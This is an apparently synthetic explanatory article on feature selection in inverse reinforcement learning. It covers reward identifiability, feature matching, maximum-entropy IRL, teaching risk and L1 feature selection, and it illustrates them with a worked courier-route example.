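# Feature selection in inverse reinforcement learning

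## How inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function from a record of the agent's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation according to how much the agent values it. Nearly all IRL methods compute that number from features, which are measured properties of a situation, such as a car's speed or lane. Feature selection is the choice of these properties. A method can only find preferences about things that its features measure, so this choice determines much of the result before learning starts.

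Researchers use IRL to teach machines tasks that people can perform but cannot easily write down as a formula, and to predict what people will do. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres from an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features. A much larger model, of travellers' route preferences on Google Maps, has 360 million parameters and draws on 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, believe it is the largest published application so far.

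### States, actions and a missing reward

Most of this work describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process. This consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. It also has a reward function R and usually a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, which is its sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, discounted if the method uses γ, and the value of a policy is its average return.

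Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function R and searches for the policy with the highest value. In IRL, the learner has every part of the decision process except R, along with demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of the person or agent whose reward is unknown. It has to find an R that explains these demonstrations.

Inferring a reward is useful when conditions change, because copying the demonstrator's actions, known as behavioural cloning, may then fail. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a car on a motorway cannot blindly follow an expert's trajectory, because the traffic differs every time. Economists infer preferences for much the same reason. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had been high for so long that past data offered little guide to the effect of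 cutting them. A team of economists estimated what car buyers valued under the old tax, then computed how those buyers would respond to other rates.

A hypothetical courier carries a parcel across a small town laid out as a grid. Three routes lead to the address, and the courier always takes route A.

| Route | Steps | Lawn cells crossed | Shaded cells | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the path | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
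| B, the shortcut | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| C, the long way | 8 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Several reward functions explain the courier's choice of route A. One has a penalty of 1 per step and 1 per lawn cell, which gives returns of −6 for A, −7 for B and −8 for C. Another has the same step penalty but a penalty of 10 per lawn cell. A third has no lawn penalty, only a penalty of 1 per step and a bonus of 1 per shaded cell, which gives returns of −2 for A and −4 for each of the other two routes.

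### Why many rewards fit any behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere also fits. Every route then earns 0, no route beats A, and A is therefore optimal, if only in a three-way tie. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified this degeneracy as a key issue for all the algorithms they proposed. Their condition for a reward to fit a policy π is a set of linear inequalities, which Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, writes out as follows for every action a:

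(P_a − P_π)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≤ 0

Here P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent always takes action a, P_π is the corresponding matrix under the observed policy, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the observed policy, so the inequality means that departing from the policy once does not lead, on average, to states with higher value. If R is zero, the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0, which holds for any policy.

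Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick, from all the rewards that fit, the one that most sharply distinguishes the observed policy from the alternatives. With a cap on the size of the reward and a penalty that favours small or sparse rewards, this becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The method rules out the zero reward, but Ng and Russell acknowledged that it is a heuristic. The courier's actual preferences may not be the ones that make route A win by the widest margin.

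Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations in one fixed environment leave some changes to the reward undetectable, however many trajectories one collects. One example is a change in the reward of a state that nobody can reach.

### Linear rewards and feature expectations

A common way to narrow the field is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

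R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s) = w · φ(s)

Each φ is a feature, and each w is a weight that sets how much the feature adds to the reward or subtracts from it. This form can greatly reduce the number of unknowns. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on grids of 128 by 128 cells, where an unrestricted reward would have 16,384 unknown numbers. They divided the grid into 64 square blocks and used one feature per block, which left 64 weights to learn. Villin and colleagues still call linear rewards standard. Assuming a linear reward confines the search to trade-offs between named quantities, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity, since setting every weight to zero is still a solution.

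It also makes policies easy to compare. If the reward is linear, the value of a policy is

E[Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w · μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature under the policy. For the courier, with no discounting, it is the first row of the table: 6 steps, 0 lawn cells, 4 shaded cells and 1 parcel. Under a linear reward, a policy's value depends only on this vector and the weights, so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every choice of weights.

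Abbeel and Ng built feature matching on that fact. If a policy's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, its value differs from the demonstrator's by at most ε for any true weights of bounded size, so the learner doesn't need to know those weights. Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the largest possible margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set, and repeats until the margin falls to ε. Mixing the policies in the right proportions gives one that performs about as well as the demonstrator.

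Their proof shows that (2k / (ε(1−γ))²) log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for the guarantee, where k is the number of features and δ is the accepted chance of failure. This number grows slightly faster than k. It is a worst-case bound, and fewer demonstrations may be enough in practice, but it gives one reason not to include every feature that comes to mind.

Matching the demonstrator's features can still produce worse behaviour if the features omit something the true reward depends on. Suppose the only feature is the number of steps. A second courier who flips a coin between B and C also averages 6 steps, and so matches the first courier without ever taking route A. The two do equally well under any reward that counts only steps. If lawns matter, however, the second courier tramples an average of 1.5 lawn cells per trip, and the guarantee no longer covers the damage. Abbeel and Ng show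 that the loss stays in proportion to the largest part of the true reward that the features miss. They also say that the algorithm need not recover the true reward, even when it matches the demonstrator's performance.

### The maximum-entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that many mixtures of policies can match the same feature expectations, and that feature matching offers no principle for choosing among them. They proposed choosing the probability distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrated features and is otherwise as spread out as possible (has maximum entropy). In the steps-only case, this gives each route a probability of one third, which averages 6 steps and adds no preference beyond what the data support.

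When each action has a certain outcome, the resulting distribution has a simple form:

P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(w · f(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′

Here f(τ) is the total of each feature along trajectory τ, so w · f(τ) is the trajectory's return. The partition function Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and one extra unit of return makes a trajectory about 2.72 times as likely. The model therefore allows for a demonstrator who sometimes chooses badly. When actions have uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues approximate a trajectory's probability by also multiplying by the transition probabilities.

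Learning means finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The logarithm of P(τ) is w · f(τ) − log Z, and the derivative of log Z with respect to the weights is the average of f over the model's own distribution. The gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, is therefore

demonstrated features − expected features

It reaches zero when the two match. With certain outcomes the problem has no false peaks, so following the gradient uphill is safe.

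In the courier example, the initial weights are −1 on steps, −1 on lawn cells and 0 on the other two features. The returns for A, B and C are then −6, −7 and −8. Their exponentials add up to about 0.0037, and dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

| Feature | Demonstrated | Expected by the model | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 6 | 5.69 | +0.31 |
| Lawn cells | 0 | 0.73 | −0.73 |
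| Shaded cells | 4 | 3.02 | +0.98 |
| Parcels | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If we leave shade out of the reward for now and move the other weights by exactly the gradient, the lawn weight drops from −1 to −1.73, as it should. The step weight rises from −1 to −0.69, even though the courier surely doesn't enjoy walking, because the model puts a quarter of its probability on the shortcut, which makes its expected number of steps too low. After the update, the shortcut's probability is below 0.02 and A's is about 0.79. The long way's probability has grown to 0.20, so the expected number of steps is now 6.36, and the next update lowers the step weight to −1.05.

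When a courier takes A every time, the weights never settle, because larger weights in the right proportions always fit the behaviour better, bringing A's probability closer to 1. Ziebart and colleagues used an optimisation method that also limits how large the weights grow.

The parcel's weight never changes, because every route delivers one parcel. The model's expected parcel count is therefore one under any weights, and the gradient is always 1 − 1 = 0. Giving the parcel a weight of 10 would raise the returns to 4, 3 and 2, but it would multiply every exponential and Z by the same factor and leave the probabilities unchanged. Delivering the parcel is presumably the purpose of the trip, yet its weight cannot be inferred from the data. The weight on shade would rise quickly if the reward included it, although the courier may only be avoiding the lawn. A usable feature has to vary between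 the demonstrated behaviour and the available alternatives, but a feature that varies may still not be one the demonstrator cares about.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and each route was described by 22 features, which recorded miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and counts of each kind of turn. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a baseline that predicted the fastest route. The other IRL methods they tried scored between 75.3% and 77.7%. To save time, they compared each demonstrated route only with a smaller set of reasonably good routes, which avoided computing Z in full. Z is impossible to sum exactly in large or continuous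 problems, so later methods estimate it from samples.

### Two tests of a learned reward

Arora and Doshi recommend testing a learned reward by training a policy on it and scoring that policy by the true reward. The gap between the policy's value and the demonstrator's is the inverse learning error. Comparing the learned and true rewards number by number is a poor test, they explain, because doubling every reward or adding a constant to all of them leaves the best policy unchanged, while a small error in a few states can change behaviour completely. Counting the states where the learned policy and the demonstrator disagree is not much better, because a single wrong action may ruin the task. Measuring the inverse learning error requires knowing the true reward, so researchers mostly do it on simulated tasks where they wrote the reward themselves.

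An evaluation of a learned reward depends on which policy is scored, because many methods train a policy alongside the reward, and that policy can behave well even if the finished reward is bad. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues froze learned rewards and trained new policies on them from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, training the original policy more during reward learning improved that policy but made the new ones worse. The researchers suspect that the comparisons used to fit the reward had come to cover mostly good behaviour, so the reward gave poor guidance to an untrained policy. They learned rewards from preferences between pairs of trajectory segments rather than from demonstrations, so the problem may also occur in IRL, but their experiment did not test that. Retraining can also succeed. *Repairing Reward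 Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports near-optimal retrained policies in three simulated environments, although in one of them, glucose monitoring, performance fell when training ran much longer than it had during reward learning.

The more demanding test is to optimise the learned reward afresh in a new setting. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of drivers recorded on a closed test track and a car that must then drive on city streets. Suppose the courier moves to a district with two routes, neither of which crosses a lawn. One takes 6 steps in full sun, and the other takes 8 steps and includes 4 shaded cells. Under a reward of −1 per step and −1 per lawn cell, the sunny route scores higher, at −6 against −8. Under a reward of −1 per step and +1 per shaded cell, the shady route scores higher, at −4 against −6. Route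 A was the best route in the old town under both rewards, so no test on the same three routes there would have revealed this difference.

Villin and colleagues measure this by computing the best policy for the learned reward in each of several environments, scoring it by the true reward, and reporting the worst shortfall. Earlier work had shown that demonstrations from as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. Their method chooses where to ask for the next demonstration, which let it reach equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. However, their guarantees assume that the true reward is linear in features given to the learner in advance.

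## Why features must separate behaviours

Feature matching works because policies with equal feature expectations have equal values under any linear reward. For the same reason, a learner cannot rank two behaviours with the same feature totals, even if the demonstrator strongly prefers one.

### Equal feature expectations give equal values

For two policies with feature expectations μ(π₁) and μ(π₂), the difference in value is

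w · μ(π₁) − w · μ(π₂) = w · (μ(π₁) − μ(π₂))

If the feature expectations are equal, the bracket on the right contains only zeros, and the difference is zero for every choice of weights. This is true however the learner finds the weights and however many demonstrations it has, so it applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the maximum-entropy model and any later method with a linear reward. A reward that is not linear in the features, such as one that multiplies two of them, can sometimes distinguish the policies, but the product is then in effect another feature.

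The converse also holds. If the feature expectations differ, then under the weights w = μ(π₁) − μ(π₂), the value of π₁ exceeds that of π₂ by the squared length of w, which is positive. So some linear reward ranks π₁ above π₂ exactly when the features separate the two policies, meaning that their feature expectations differ.

A single set of weights must make the demonstrator's policy better than all the alternatives at once, so it is not enough for the features to separate that policy from each alternative in turn. When an agent chooses between policies at random, the feature expectations of the mixture are the weighted average of those of its parts. If the demonstrator's feature expectations equal those of a mixture of other policies, the demonstrator's value is an average of theirs, and at least one of them must do as well or better. Geometrically, the demonstrator's policy can be the single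 best policy only if its feature expectations lie at a corner of the region filled by the feature expectations of all policies.

Features therefore need to separate two behaviours wherever the true reward ranks them differently. They don't need to separate behaviours the demonstrator is indifferent between, such as carrying a parcel in the left or the right hand. A feature can also separate behaviours without mattering to the demonstrator. If route A is the only route that passes a bakery, a count of bakeries is enough on its own to make A the best route under any positive weight, yet the courier may never have noticed the bakery. A feature is spurious if it distinguishes the demonstrations from the alternatives but plays no part in the demonstrator's reward.

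### Testing feature sets on the courier

The table shows the return of each of the courier's three routes, with penalties of p per step and q per lawn cell and a bonus of r per shaded cell.

| Features | A | B | C | A is the only best route if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | −6p | −4p | −8p | never |
| Lawn | 0 | −3q | 0 | never |
| Lawn and shade | 4r | −3q | 4r | never |
| Steps and lawn | −6p | −4p − 3q | −8p | p > 0 and q > ⅔p |
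| Steps and shade | −6p + 4r | −4p | −8p + 4r | p > 0 and r > ½p |

The number of steps distinguishes A from B and from C, but A takes more steps than B and fewer than C. B is therefore best if the reward penalises steps, and C is best if it favours them. The number of steps also can't distinguish A from a coin flip between B and C, which takes the same number of steps on average.

The courier never crosses a lawn, so someone who looked only at the demonstrations might well choose lawn as the first feature. But route C doesn't cross a lawn either, so A and C tie under every weight. Adding shade doesn't break the tie, because both routes have the same amount of it.

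Steps and lawn together are enough to make A the best route. A penalty per step rules out C. The shortcut is 2 steps shorter than A but crosses 3 lawn cells, so A beats it if the penalty per lawn cell is more than two thirds of the penalty per step. But steps and shade work equally well, because lawn and shade are confounded in this town. On all three routes, the number of shaded cells equals 4 minus four thirds of the number of lawn cells. A bonus of ¾q per shaded cell therefore has the same effect as a penalty of q per lawn cell, apart from adding 3q to every route's total reward.

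Watching the courier make occasional mistakes doesn't help either. Suppose the courier follows the maximum-entropy model, with a true reward of −1 per step and −1 per lawn cell. A reward of −1 per step and +0.75 per shaded cell gives returns of −3, −4 and −5. Each is 3 higher than the true return, so the two rewards give every route the same probability, and an observer couldn't tell which reward is right from any number of trips through this town.

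A second yard distinguishes the two rewards. It has two routes of 5 steps each. Route D has no lawn or shade, while route E has 3 lawn cells and 4 shaded cells. The true reward gives −5 for D and −8 for E, so the courier takes D about 95% of the time. The shade reward fitted the old town perfectly, but here it gives −5 for D and −2 for E, so it predicts that the courier will take E about 95% of the time.

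The second yard alone would not have been enough, since steps don't vary there and shade increases with lawn, but data from both yards determine all the weights. In the maximum-entropy model, the natural logarithm of the ratio of two routes' probabilities equals the difference between their returns. Comparing A with C gives 2p, comparing A with B gives 3q + 4r − 2p, and comparing D with E gives 3q − 4r. For this courier the three values are 2, 1 and 3, so p = 1, q = 1 and r = 0. A courier who never made mistakes would reveal less, because always taking D would show only that 3q is greater than 4r, and shade could still affect the courier's choices.

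### Missing, constant and confounded features

A feature is missing if the demonstrator cares about a property that no feature measures. A missing feature can distort the weights of the others. If steps are the only feature and the courier always takes A, the best-fitting weight on steps is zero, because a zero weight makes the three routes equally likely and their average length is 6 steps, the same as A's. That weight implies that the courier doesn't mind walking, when in fact the courier walked further to spare a lawn.

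A constant feature has the same total for every available behaviour, as the parcel count does. Whether a feature is constant depends on which alternatives the learner considers. If staying at the depot is a fourth option, with no steps, no lawn and no parcel, then the courier's decision to set out shows that a delivery is worth more than 6 steps. Without that option, the parcel's weight stays unknown, and leaving it at zero is risky. A machine trained only on the penalties for steps and lawn, and free to stay at the depot, would never leave, because a return of 0 is higher than −6.

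Confounded features vary together in the available data. Dropping one of them makes the weights unique again, but only by assuming that the dropped feature doesn't affect the reward, which the data can't establish. New data in which the features vary separately can show whether this is true, as can outside knowledge, such as the courier's own account.

### Teaching risk

The damage from a missing feature depends on how much of the true reward it carries. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measured this with a quantity they call teaching risk. In their model, a teacher knows every feature φ in the true reward, whose weights w* form a vector of length 1. The learner sees only Aφ, where the matrix A may drop some features or blend them together. A change v in the features is invisible to the learner if Av = 0. The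 teaching risk is the largest gain in true reward from an invisible change of length 1 or less:

ρ(A; w*) = max w* · v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

It is 0 if the learner's features are enough to express the true reward, and 1 if they capture none of it.

Suppose the courier dislikes steps and lawn cells equally, so that w* = (−1, −1)/√2. A watcher who sees only steps has A = (1 0) and cannot see changes of the form (0, t), which alter only the lawn count. The most valuable such change of unit length is one fewer lawn cell, t = −1, which gives a teaching risk of 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the watcher also sees lawn cells, the risk is 0.

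If a learner exactly matches the teacher's feature expectations as it observes them, it cannot detect the remaining difference between their policies. The definition then implies that the gap in true value is at most ρ · ‖μ(π_T) − μ(π_L)‖, where π_T is the teacher's policy and π_L the learner's. The coin-flipping courier differs from the original by 1.5 lawn cells, so the bound is 0.71 × 1.5, or about 1.06, which is also the actual loss.

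Another version of the bound covers learners that match only approximately. It replaces the distance between the two policies with the greatest distance between any two policies, and adds a term for the matching error. This version requires less information but is looser. In the courier's town, the greatest distance is 5, between B and C, so the bound for a perfect match rises to about 3.5.

The formula for teaching risk doesn't depend on the environment. A watcher who sees steps and shade also has a teaching risk of 0.71 because they still can't see lawns, even though matching steps and shade in the old town would match lawn exactly. A high teaching risk therefore allows a large loss but doesn't guarantee one.

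Haug and colleagues also show that the best behaviour is not always the best demonstration. In their example, rewards rise from −1 to 1 along a corridor of five cells, and the learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. If the teacher walks right and shuttles between the last two cells, a learner that walks left and shuttles between the first two matches the demonstration perfectly but gets the worst possible result. If the teacher instead shuttles between the middle cell and the cell to its right, the learner may still choose the wrong side, but it loses much less.

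In experiments on 20-by-20 grids with 100 features, the researchers gave learners random matrices with 1 to 100 rows. Performance varied less among learners as the teaching risk fell. Many learners did well despite a high risk, especially with little discounting, because they then needed to find only one good region, even if it was far away. In another experiment, a teacher added features one at a time from a set of 70, always choosing the one that reduced the risk most. Over 100 random grids, this worked much better than adding features at random and slightly worse than simulating the learner's training with every candidate, which took far longer. Calculating the risk requires the true weights, so a teacher who knows them can use it to choose features, but a learner cannot use it to check its own.

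### Separation as a classification problem

A learner can check whether its features separate the demonstrator's choices from the alternatives. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012) presents SCIRL, an algorithm built around this check. SCIRL trains a classifier to pick the action the demonstrator took in each state. For each action a, it estimates μ(s, a), the discounted feature totals that would follow if the demonstrator took a once in state s and then behaved as usual. The classifier scores each action as θ · μ(s, a) and adjusts θ until the demonstrator's action scores highest in as many states as possible. This score is also the action's value under the reward θ · φ(s), so the classifier's weights can be used as reward weights.

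Suppose the courier's first step from the depot determines the route. The inputs for the three possible first steps are then the feature totals of A, B and C. With steps as the only feature, these totals are 6, 4 and 8, and no weight gives A the highest score. This causes a classification error, which a researcher can measure without knowing the true reward. But a low error doesn't guarantee that the features are good. Steps and shade, for example, would produce no errors in the old town.

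Classification also discourages the zero reward, under which every action gets the same score. With three actions, the classifier would then have to guess and would be wrong two times out of three. Klein and colleagues prove a bound on how far the demonstrator can be from optimal under the learned reward:

average shortfall ≤ (C / (1 − γ)) · (ε_Q + 2γ‖R‖ε_c / (1 − γ))

Here ε_c is the classifier's error rate, ε_Q measures the error in the estimated values, and ‖R‖ is the size of the largest reward. C is at least 1, and grows if other policies can lead to states that the demonstrator rarely visits. With γ = 0.9, perfect value estimates and an error rate of 1%, the bound allows a shortfall of 1.8‖R‖ or more, while the value of any policy is at most 10‖R‖. The choice of features affects the bound through ε_c, because features that fail to separate actions limit how low the error rate can go.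 The bound concerns only whether the learned reward explains the demonstrator, so a reward based on shade can satisfy it as well as one based on lawn.

Klein and colleagues tested SCIRL on a simulated three-lane highway, using 729 features that each marked one combination of car positions and speed. With about 100 recorded transitions, SCIRL performed as well as a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm that had a full model of the simulator, and both came close to the demonstrator's performance. SCIRL was also about a hundred times faster, because it never had to compute the best policy for a trial reward. A plain classifier that copied actions did worse with 400 transitions than SCIRL did with about ten. Klein and colleagues mention an earlier driving study whose features were so informative that random positive weights already gave acceptable driving.

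The experiment used only the demonstrator's trajectories, so the algorithm had no data on what would have happened after other actions. Klein and colleagues assumed that a wrong action only delays the right one by a step, which makes its feature totals γ times the demonstrator's. The classifier therefore doesn't compare the demonstrator's choice with the actual results of other actions. If γ is 0.9 and the courier's totals are 6 steps and 1 parcel, every rejected action gets 5.4 steps and 0.9 parcels, and the classifier can fit the data by rewarding walking. The assumption probably did less harm on the highway, where a good driver spends most of the time in good states and each state had its own feature.

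### Identifying a reward from several environments

No classifier can tell lawn from shade if all its data come from the old town. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish this kind of ambiguity, which further experiments can remove, from ambiguity that comes only from how the reward is represented. They treat rewards that differ only in scale or by an added constant as the same. In the courier's case, the constant would also have to apply after delivery, or longer trips would collect more of it. They also set aside constant rewards, which, like the zero reward, fit any behaviour. Experiments can resolve the remaining ambiguity if the learner can choose the environments, and the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision.

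Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple procedure for this. In every state, the person can either stay or move to a reference state with a reward of 0. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty to staying and sees which option the person takes. This is like offering the courier money to stand on a lawn and changing the amount until the courier's answer changes. Each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards for all states at once. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations fix each one to within 0.001. Because the bonuses and penalties are known, they also fix the scale of the reward.

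Learners can rarely choose their tasks so freely. When someone else sets the tasks, Amin and colleagues can no longer guarantee identification, but they can limit the number of serious mistakes. Their learner keeps a region of possible weights and acts on the weights at its centre. After a mistake, the person demonstrates the right behaviour, and the learner discards the weights that score it lower than the learner's own attempt. Which weights it discards depends on the difference between the two behaviours' feature expectations, so a demonstration carries information only about features on which they differ. The number of mistakes is at most of the order of d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of features and ε is the loss that the person will tolerate. This bound depends on the number of features but not the number of states, which is another argument for a short feature list, provided that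 no relevant feature is missing.

Both of these results assume that the demonstrator always acts optimally. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume instead that better actions are only more likely, much as in the maximum-entropy model. They show that every reward that fits a policy π then has the form

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

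where λ sets how random the choices are, s′ is the next state, and v can be any function of the state. On a grid with 100 states and 4 actions, the reward has 400 unknown numbers. The policy supplies 300, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and the 100 values of v remain free. The underlying difficulty is that one policy doesn't show whether an action is attractive in itself or because of where it leads.

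Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two demonstrators with the same reward determine that reward up to a constant if the demonstrators discount the future differently or act in sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for "sufficiently different". The two demonstrators' values are 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states, and the two policies give a set of linear equations for them. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that 2|S| − 1 of the equations are independent.

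Rolland and colleagues also found that no number of demonstrators is enough when part of the state, such as the weather or the stock market, changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. The courier may love sunny days, but the sun shines equally often whichever route the courier takes. In every environment, a feature that depends only on the weather therefore has the same average value for all routes, so its weight cannot influence any choice.

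Restricting the reward to a list of features can remove this ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues tested a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes at random. With 400 states and an unrestricted reward, the matrix had rank 552, below the required 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the extended matrix had its full rank of 803, and they recovered the weights exactly. None of the three features depends on productivity alone, so the list excludes the part of the reward that cannot be inferred from behaviour. But the theorem assumes that the true reward is a combination of the listed features. If it isn't, the weights can be unique and still wrong, as they are for steps and shade in the old town.

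The results of Cao and Rolland require the learner to know how strongly each demonstrator discounts the future. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) drops this requirement. In a toy problem with two demonstrators, every pair of discount factors produced a unique reward that fitted the behaviour, and about 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) consider several imperfect demonstrators in a single environment. They assume a known limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, and keep only the rewards consistent with all these limits. Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge this set of rewards, and is certain to shrink it if the newcomer's limit is small compared with the time they spend on state-action pairs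 that nobody has visited before. For example, if 100 pairs have already been visited and the newcomer spends half their time on new ones, the limit must be below 0.005 to guarantee that the set shrinks, on a scale where the rewards of all pairs add up to 1. If the demonstrators are varied enough, none of them needs to be close to optimal. However, a constant reward satisfies every limit, so Kim and colleagues add conditions to exclude rewards that fail to separate the demonstrators from worse behaviour.

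### When imitation is enough

A learner does not need to identify the reward if it only has to reproduce behaviour in the environment where it was observed. Amin and colleagues point out that if the task never changes, the learner can copy the first demonstration and be right every time. Predicting what people will do after the environment changes, however, requires the specific reward behind their behaviour, as Cao and colleagues note. Rawat and Rust find that disciplines differ along the same lines, as economists prioritise the effects of new policies and IRL researchers prioritise training agents from demonstrations.

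Constant and confounded features do no harm when the learner only has to imitate the demonstrator in an unchanged environment. The parcel's weight affects no choice in the old town, and a penalty on lawn and a bonus on shade lead to the same route. A missing feature can still do harm, as with the courier who matches A's steps by flipping a coin between B and C. Copying actions directly avoids this problem but needs demonstrations of nearly every situation the learner will face. On the simulated highway, Klein and colleagues scored each method from random starting states, including ones the demonstrator rarely visited, and the classifier that copied actions did badly.

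A learned reward can also work in a different environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that any reward that fits two demonstrators will produce optimal behaviour in a third environment if watching a demonstrator there would not constrain the reward further. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent. The reward was never identifiable, but the one learned from four demonstrators with different wind patterns also gave the optimal policy under new patterns. By the same reasoning, the courier's shade reward would work in any town where shade decreases by four cells for every three cells of lawn added. It fails in the second yard because shade and lawn increase together there.

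## Selecting features from a list of candidates

Choosing features by teaching risk requires the true weights, which a learner that has only demonstrations doesn't know. The usual procedure for such a learner is to generate a list of candidate features, score each one, keep those with the best scores, and fit weights to them. Some methods combine scoring and fitting by giving every candidate a weight and adding a penalty that keeps most weights at zero.

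### Sparsity penalties

The standard penalty is the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. *Greedy Algorithms for Sparse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) writes it out for ordinary regression, where statisticians call the method the LASSO. The learner minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + β‖w‖₁

Here X holds the features, y holds the values to predict, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An IRL method replaces the squared error with a measure of how poorly the reward explains the demonstrations.

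In the maximum-entropy model, the penalty keeps a feature's weight at zero unless the feature's demonstrated and expected totals differ by more than β. This favours features on which the demonstrator differs from the alternatives, and it gives zero weight to a constant feature, such as the parcel count.

An L1 penalty can hide confounding but does not resolve it. For the courier, the absolute weights add up to 2 in the true reward (−1 per step and −1 per lawn cell) but only 1.75 in its equivalent in the old town (−1 per step and +0.75 per shaded cell), so the penalty favours shade. The totals differ only because the shade count varies by 4 cells between routes and the lawn count by 3. If the learner first rescales both counts to run from 0 to 1, the penalties are equal and the choice is arbitrary. An L1 penalty also assumes that the true reward uses few of the candidates. If the demonstrator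 had many slight preferences, the learned reward would omit most of them.

*Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan, Pastor et al., 2013) used an L1 penalty to select features for robot grasping, and reported better results than earlier algorithms on high-dimensional problems. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) combines the L1 penalty with a penalty on squared weights, and applies both to the change in the weights at each iteration, so that the weights of the most important features change first. Each update changes only a few weights, but the final reward may still use every feature.

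Jetchev and Toussaint (2011), in *Task Space Retrieval Using Inverse Feedback Control*, used an L1 penalty to select features for robot grasping. They recorded 27 grasps by an arm and hand with 14 joints, operated by a hand-designed controller. They marked eight points on the robot and the object, and used the position of each point relative to every other, plus the distance between them, as candidates. This gave 224 features. Removing redundant features by checking correlations left 100, and the L1 penalty reduced these to about 40. The most important of these measured the object's position relative to the fingers. The learned cost produced grasps with an average error of 0.08, close to the controller's 0.06, where an error below 0.25 means a good grasp.

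Jetchev and Toussaint created up to 60 alternatives to each recorded pose by adding random noise to the joint angles, and trained the cost to be lower for the recorded pose than for the alternatives. The number of alternatives seemed to matter more than the number of demonstrations, and as few as three demonstrations could be enough.

### Polynomial candidates and moment matching

The candidates for the robot came from the geometry of grasping. Often there is no such source, especially when the state consists of continuous quantities such as angles and speeds. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives formal guarantees for an L1-penalised method, but leaves continuous states to future work. The state variables themselves are usually too limited as features. For example, a linear reward on angular velocity can favour turning left or turning right,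 but it can't favour standing still over both.

Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generate candidates automatically by taking every state variable, its square, and its product with every other state variable. With d variables, this gives d + d(d+1)/2 candidates. They tested the method on three simulated control tasks whose standard versions have 3, 4 and 6 variables, and therefore 9, 14 and 27 candidates.

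They argue for quadratic features because matching them also matches the mean and covariance of the demonstrator's states. If s is the vector of state variables, feature matching makes E[s] and E[ssᵀ] the same for the learner and the demonstrator. The covariance is E[ssᵀ] − E[s]E[s]ᵀ, so it is also the same.

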